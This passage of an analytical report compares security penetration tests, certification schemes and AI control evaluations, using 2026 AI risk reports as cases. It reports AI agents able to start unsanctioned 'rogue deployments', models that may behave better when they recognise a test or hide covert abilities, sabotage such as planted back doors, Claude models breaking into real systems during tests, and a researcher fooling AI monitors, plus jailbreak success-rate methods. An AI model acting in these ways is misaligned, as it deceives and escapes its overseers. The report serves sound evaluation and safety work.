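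An evaluation that finds no problems with one model does not show that its successor has none. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) therefore limits its conclusions to a four-week period. METR assessed AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and concluded that they could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", meaning groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make them very hard to shut down. METR expected this to change substantially within months and tentatively planned another assessment for late 2026.

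The developer knows when its model changes, whereas a website's owner can't know when a better hacker will target the site. The developer can keep the old tests and rerun them on each new model with little effort. But those tests cover only attacks that people have already thought of, so the red team also has to search for new attacks with the new model's help.

Safeguards can get worse even if the model stays the same. Balesni and colleagues warn that human reviewers may become less vigilant after long periods without incidents, and that the AI may learn about the safeguards during deployment. They recommend several layers of protection and regular simulated attacks, like undercover tests at airports.

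Redwood Research expects repeated testing to stop working eventually, because models will become too powerful for evaluators to tell whether the safeguards hold. Its proposal is meant for the period before that, when AI systems are already useful enough to help make their successors safer.

### The three kinds of test compared

The last column below shows how a clean result from a control evaluation compares with one from the other two kinds of test.

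| | Penetration test | Force-on-force exercise | Control evaluation | Evidence from the control evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary | Hired testers represent unknown attackers | A trained team represents the attackers in the design basis threat | People and AI models represent an AI that the developer can study and copy | Stronger while the red team can match the AI, unclear after that |
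| Knowledge | Testers may know almost nothing or have full documentation | Attackers plan with knowledge of the site, and guards know roughly when to expect them | The red team can know more about the safeguards than the AI does | Stronger, unless the AI learns what the red team knows |
| Attempts | Usually one campaign of a week or two | One or two exercises every three years | Thousands of automated runs, but few independent campaigns | Stronger for known attacks, unclear for new ones |
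| Realism | The real system, with some exclusions | The real site, with simulated weapons and forewarned guards | Often stand-in tasks and harmless substitutes for damage | Weaker, especially for slow strategies |
| Repair | The client fixes the flaws and can repeat the attacks | The plant fixes its weaknesses, but may wait years for the next exercise | The blue team makes repairs and the red team attacks again before deployment | Unclear, because the repairs may stop only the attacks that the red team found |
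| Shelf life | Until the system changes or better attackers arrive | Until the defences or the likely attackers change | Until the model, its tasks or the safeguards change, often within months | Weaker, though the developer knows when the model changes |

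## How standards and safety reports state what a test showed

Most people who rely on a security test see only a certificate or a sentence in a company's risk report. Whoever wrote it had to decide which limits of the test to mention. Product certifiers and bank supervisors have fairly strict conventions for this. AI developers are still working theirs out, and outside reviewers have begun to check their reports.

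### Certificates that grade the attacker

The Common Criteria, the successor to the Orange Book, are international rules for evaluating security products. Under these rules, a laboratory calculates the "attack potential" of each attack it finds by adding up scores for the time, expertise, knowledge of the product, access and equipment that the attack requires.

If a laboratory finds a way to get an encryption key out of an office router, the attack gets a score in the table at that point, and again after someone publishes a tool that automates it.

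| Factor | When the laboratory finds it | Points | With the published tool | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Three weeks | 4 | A few hours | 0 |
| Expertise | An expert | 6 | A competent technician | 3 |
| Knowledge of the product | Design documents that the vendor shares only under agreement | 3 | Public information | 0 |
| Access | Several weeks with the router | 4 | Less than a day | 1 |
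| Equipment | Standard | 0 | Standard | 0 |
| Total | | 17 | | 4 |

A total up to 9 is "basic", 10 to 13 "enhanced-basic", 14 to 19 "moderate", 20 to 24 "high", and anything higher "beyond high". The vendor chooses which grade of attacker the product should resist, and the product passes if the laboratory finds no attack within that attacker's reach. A router with a 17-point flaw can therefore earn a certificate for resisting enhanced-basic attackers, even though the laboratory knows how to break it. Once the tool is public, the router would fail at every grade.

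The certificate covers one version of the product, set up as the laboratory tested it, and carries no warranty. It also depends on the security target, which sets out the threats the product should resist and what the laboratory may assume about the product's surroundings. In 2002 Microsoft obtained a certificate for Windows 2000 at the fourth of seven assurance levels, but against requirements written for a well-managed group of users who were not hostile. That was a reasonable claim about an office network but no evidence about a computer open to attackers on the internet, and a buyer who saw only the word "certified" could not have known the difference. Honeywell's announcement that the Air Force had "certified" Multics left out all such limits.

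The scores measure the difficulty of the attacks that the laboratory found, so they can't rule out an easier one that it missed. They are also based on human attackers. If anyone can pay for an AI model to do a month of expert work overnight, many attacks score lower for both time and expertise, and older certificates overstate how hard the products are to attack.

### Tests without a pass mark

European bank supervisors avoid giving a verdict. They use threat-led testing, which follows TIBER-EU, a framework that the European Central Bank published in 2018. Specialists first study which criminal or state groups would plausibly attack a particular bank, and how. A red team then imitates those groups against the bank's live systems, with only a few of the bank's staff aware of the test. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required threat-led testing of selected financial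 firms since January 2025, normally every three years, with at least 12 weeks of active attack.

If the red team gets stuck, the bank can give it a "leg-up", such as a working account, so that the test also covers the inner defences. Afterwards the attackers and defenders review the attacks together, and the bank writes a plan for repairs. The supervisor attests that the test followed the rules.

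A bank gets this attestation whether the red team took over its payment system or failed to get in at all, so the attestation alone is no evidence that the bank is secure. A bank that advertised having "passed" would be overclaiming. The evidence about its security is in the confidential findings and the repair plan.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission is also dropping its verdicts, but DORA requires testers to be more independent of the organizations they test than they will be in nuclear exercises run by operators. Under DORA, the specialists who study the threats must come from outside the bank, and the most significant banks must also hire outside red teams.

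The UK's National Cyber Security Centre advises ordinary organisations to think of a penetration test as being like a financial audit. An auditor checks whether the accounts department does its job but doesn't keep the books. Likewise, a penetration test should check whether an organisation's own process for finding and fixing flaws works, and should not be its main way of finding them. Ideally, the staff already know everything the testers will report. The centre also warns that a test checks only for known kinds of problem, and only on the day it is run.

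This advice suggests an easy way to interpret a test. Staff can list the flaws they already know about, withhold the list from the testers, and count how many the testers find. If the testers report only 3 out of 10, the lack of other findings is weak evidence that the rest of the system is secure. The evidence is stronger if they report 9, although the flaws that staff found are probably easier to find than the ones they missed.

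### AI risk reports in 2026

In their risk reports, AI developers claim that the chance of a catastrophe is small, which is a larger claim than a certificate makes. In February 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6 as "very low but not negligible". The company considered eight ways the model might do serious damage, such as hiding back doors in code or deliberately doing poor work on safety research. It based the rating on tests of the model's behaviour, limits on its abilities, and safeguards such as monitoring.

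METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), based on an unredacted version of the report, found the evidence "generally clearly represented". When it published the review, METR (2026) explained that the main disagreement was about how sensitive the behavioural tests were, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. In Kaur's terms, METR doubted that q1, the chance of catching a misaligned model, was as high as Anthropic's argument needed.

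A safety report can easily overstate by accident how much of a system was tested. Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April. Three days later, it revised the report to make clear that the red team had attacked one key component of the monitoring system, not the full system. The full system might be harder to defeat than that component, because other components could catch what it misses, or easier, because an attacker could find a way around it. Anthropic recorded the change in a public changelog, so readers could see that the first wording had been too broad.

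A test can also lead to a reassuring conclusion when the safeguards fail. According to METR (2026), one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic playing an AI model, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But METR judged that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. It concluded that defeating them "would be very hard for current models".

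That conclusion follows only if current models have to write out their plans and the monitors read what they write. METR described what would have happened under those conditions, which is weaker evidence than rerunning the test with the notes included. The conclusion will no longer hold once models can plan an attack without writing it down.

### The August risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that models can't yet do this. Its first claim is that they are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". Seven more claims follow, and together they support an overall rating of the danger from misaligned models.

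The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz went through the argument claim by claim in *Anthropic Risk Report*. He explains that Anthropic divides the danger into misalignment it knows about, unknown misalignment that affects a model's behaviour broadly, and unknown misalignment that appears only in certain situations. For each kind, Anthropic multiplies the chance that the problem exists, the harm it would do, and the share of that harm that the safeguards would fail to prevent. These factors resemble the three that Balesni and colleagues proposed.

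Mowshowitz points out that several of the eight claims depend on the claim that models lack strong covert abilities, so the eight are not separate layers of protection. The evidence for that claim comes partly from tests, and a model with such abilities might hide them when tested. Anthropic lists this possibility first among the limitations of its argument.

Mowshowitz rejects the seventh claim, "threat modeling is sufficient", which is about coverage. Anthropic listed eight dangers and then explained how it dealt with each. Success against those eight would be evidence about unlisted dangers only if Anthropic had not prepared specifically for the eight, just as an exam tests a student's wider knowledge only if the student has not seen the questions. Mowshowitz adds that the July incident at OpenAI mostly involved incidental harm, while Anthropic's scenarios are about deliberate harm. Geer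 and Harthorne's point that nobody has a complete list of flaws also applies here.

Together, the claims implied that the risk was very low, but Anthropic rated it "low", one step worse than in February, because it had become less certain. This is a good precedent because the published rating was more cautious than the argument behind it. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports one reason for caution. Anthropic wrote, about an unreleased internal model, that its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". A test can't show that the newest model is no more dangerous than the last when every recent model gets nearly full marks.

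The same document contained a correction to an earlier assessment. Anthropic uses automatic filters to stop its models from helping anyone build biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap in this filtering, from May 2025 to April 2026, which led Anthropic to downgrade its February assessment. Red teams could have attacked the filters for years without discovering the gap, because they would have been testing filters that were switched on. Supporting a claim that a safeguard protects a company's users requires checking where it runs as well as whether it works.

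The February and August assessments both apply for a limited time. In February, Anthropic planned to issue a new one every three to six months, and the August document covers models only up to 15 July.

### A search through 481 million transcripts

Anthropic's search for past incidents is one of the clearer examples of a clean result reported together with how much was searched. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found the three cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts.

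Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this scan missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. The company found these transcripts in August while preparing material for METR, and they contained a fourth incident. It then screened about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude read the 9.2 million that were flagged. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

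The four known incidents worked as positive controls. Finding all four suggests that the search detects at least 47% of incidents like these. But all four came from tests built by the same partner, so they are weak evidence of how well the search finds other kinds of incident. Claude also never read the other 472 million transcripts, and one Claude model may share another's blind spots. Anthropic claimed only that the scan had found nothing else of similar severity, which the evidence supports, though it doesn't establish that there were only four incidents.

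The table sets this search beside METR's test of the monitors and Anthropic's August assessment of misaligned models.

| | METR's test of the monitors | August assessment | Search of transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary | A researcher acting in place of a model | A misaligned model attempting any of eight kinds of serious damage | Claude models breaking into real systems during tests |
| Who did it | An outside researcher with internal access | Anthropic, with later reviews by METR | Anthropic, using Claude |
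| Effort | Several weeks | Behavioural tests, training experiments and experience with earlier models | 481 million transcripts screened and 9.2 million read |
| Coverage | The software that monitors agents for severe misbehaviour | Models up to 15 July 2026, including an unreleased one | Red-team work, many other tests, training runs and logs |
| Claim | Defeating the monitors would be very hard for current models | The risk is low | No other incidents as serious |
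| What would end it | Models that can plan without writing, or monitors that don't read the plans | A more capable model, or evidence of covert abilities | New transcripts, or incidents that leave no sign of internet access |

### What outside reviewers could check

An outside review is worth more if the reviewer could see the evidence and was free to publish an unfavourable conclusion. METR's two reviews of the August document differed a good deal in how much of the evidence METR could see.

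In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the document and called their review "relatively lightweight". They could check whether the conclusion followed from the stated evidence, but not whether the evidence was right. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) summed up their verdict as questioning the methodology while affirming that the risk was low.

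Anthropic could have vetoed this review but did not, and it made no redactions. The power to veto still weakens the evidence, because readers might never learn about an unfavourable review that a company blocked. The same selection problem arises when attackers break a system without telling anyone.

METR had much more access for the section on automated research, which covers the danger of AI rapidly speeding up its own development. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Quoting only the first finding would give the impression that METR had endorsed the whole section.

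A reviewer can also agree with a conclusion without accepting the argument for it. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the equivalent section of the February document and did not think it adequately supported a rating of "very low".

Readers had to take much of the November review on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster. METR responded by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is better than no table, because readers can see how much they are missing. In its earlier assessment of four companies, METR could state that nothing important to its conclusions had been withheld, apart from exceptions noted in the text.

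A public document can also leave out uncertainty that was stated in a private one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's statement about how much AI was speeding up its research. The public version was "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the best estimate was just under two and more likely too high than too low, but Anthropic also considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. The public wording was consistent with the best estimate, but readers would have learned more from "about two, and possibly more".

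### When attack success rates can be compared

Many AI safety reports state a result as an attack success rate. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that there is often no sound basis for the natural conclusion that the system with the lower rate is safer. For the comparison to be valid, the rates must estimate quantities that are worth comparing and must measure them accurately. Medical researchers would not compare two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one, but AI researchers make similar comparisons.

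In one published study, a new jailbreaking method succeeded on 89% of harmful requests, and an established method on 31%. With the new method, the researchers sampled 392 answers to each request and counted the request as a success if the answer they selected was harmful. With the established method, they sampled one answer. A request that gets a harmful answer 1% of the time has a 98% chance of getting at least one in 392 attempts, so much of the difference could come from the extra attempts.

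Chouldechova and colleagues checked how much repetition alone can raise the success rate. They gave Llama 2, an older open model, 160 requests from another study without using a jailbreak. That study had reported a 31% success rate with one attempt per request. With 50 attempts per request, at a setting that made the answers more random, the rate was 83%. The best of that study's 17 jailbreaking methods had scored 88%, although with a different judge.

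Evaluators can accurately report either no harmful answers or many from the same system, depending on how many times they try each request. If each of 100 requests gets a harmful answer 1% of the time, evaluators who try each request once have a 37% chance of seeing no harmful answers. If they try each one 392 times, they should expect about 98 of the 100 to produce a harmful answer at least once.

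Test questions can also be wrong. One of the 160 supposedly forbidden requests was about how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that only one of ten requests in the political activities category clearly broke OpenAI's rules. The original study had described a success rate of over 80% in this category as a failure of OpenAI's safeguards.

The judge that decides which attacks succeeded is another source of error. If it correctly recognises a share t of the real successes and wrongly counts a share f of the failures, then

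measured rate = t × true rate + f × (1 − true rate)

In an example from the paper, attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems. The judge is 80% accurate on both, but it measures a success rate of 46% for the first and 60% for the second because its mistakes differ. This happens if it recognises 76% of real successes against the first system and 90% against the second, while wrongly counting 16% and 30% of the failures as successes.

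When a test records no successes, the dangerous mistakes are real successes that the judge missed. After 500 independent attempts with no recorded success, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.6% on the success rate. That bound rises to about 0.8% if the judge misses 24% of real successes, and to 6% if it misses 90%.

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend defining exactly what a rate measures, checking that the test requests would be harmful to answer, and reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each system and attack method. Kaur's reporting template covers some of these points. None of this applies to a red team that only wants to show that a weakness exists.

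### The DEF CON criticism

Hackers at DEF CON, the largest hacker conference, had raised a more basic objection in the first *Hackers' Almanack*, a 2025 report produced with the University of Chicago and summarised in Slashdot's *Hackers Call Current AI Security Testing 'Bullshit'*. Nearly 500 people had tested AI models at the conference, and even newcomers found vulnerabilities. But Sven Cattell, who leads the conference's AI Village, said that public red-teaming of a model was "not possible" because documentation of what models are supposed to do was fragmented and the evaluations in it were inadequate.

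In Common Criteria terms, the models had no proper security target. Without one, a tester can't show that a strange answer is a flaw, and a developer can report no flaws without having said what would count as one. This objection applies mainly to open-ended tests. Anthropic's jailbreak challenge showed that public red-teaming is possible, and it worked because Anthropic had specified eight forbidden questions in advance.

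The report proposed a public register of AI flaws, modelled on the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list that the software industry has used since 1999. One Slashdot reader doubted the system could work for AI, because models are so unlike traditional software. Another thought a common reporting standard could do no harm, but said most flaws in AI products were familiar ones, such as failures to check who is allowed to see what. A third wanted developers to prevent flaws in the first place, as makers of aircraft software try to. Someone asked in reply how anyone could tell software without vulnerabilities from software whose vulnerabilities nobody had found.

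A register would not answer that question either, because it lists only what people have found. But it would help evaluators choose realistic weaknesses to plant as positive controls, and readers could use it to check whether a red team had tried the attacks that worked elsewhere.

### One clean result, stated twice

Suppose a company has an AI agent that answers customers' questions about their bills. It hires two outside red teams to find out whether the agent could secretly send customer records out of the company, and neither team succeeds. The company then announces:

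> Independent experts have confirmed that our AI agent cannot leak customer data.

The word "cannot" implies that a leak is impossible, but the test showed only that the teams did not find one. "Our AI agent" covers next year's model, which nobody has tested, and "leak" covers methods that the company told the teams not to try. Readers also can't tell how skilled the experts were.

The company does know something about that. It had given each team ten copies of the system with planted weaknesses, and between them the teams found 16 of the 20. They therefore miss about 20% of such weaknesses, and the true figure could plausibly be 40%. If the teams' misses are independent and a safe system would always pass, the clean result reduces the probability that the system is unsafe from 50% to about 4%, or to 14% at the higher miss rate. That is useful evidence, and the company could have described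 it like this:

> In October 2026, two outside teams of three people spent four weeks trying to make version 3 of our billing agent send customer records out of the company without raising an alarm. We paid them and set the limits of the test. They controlled what the agent did and knew how our safeguards worked. Neither team succeeded. In separate trials, they found 16 of the 20 weaknesses we had planted, so they may have missed a real one. We did not test attacks that involve several copies of the agent or take longer than a day. This result applies to version 3 with its current safeguards and access, and we will repeat the test before we change any of them.
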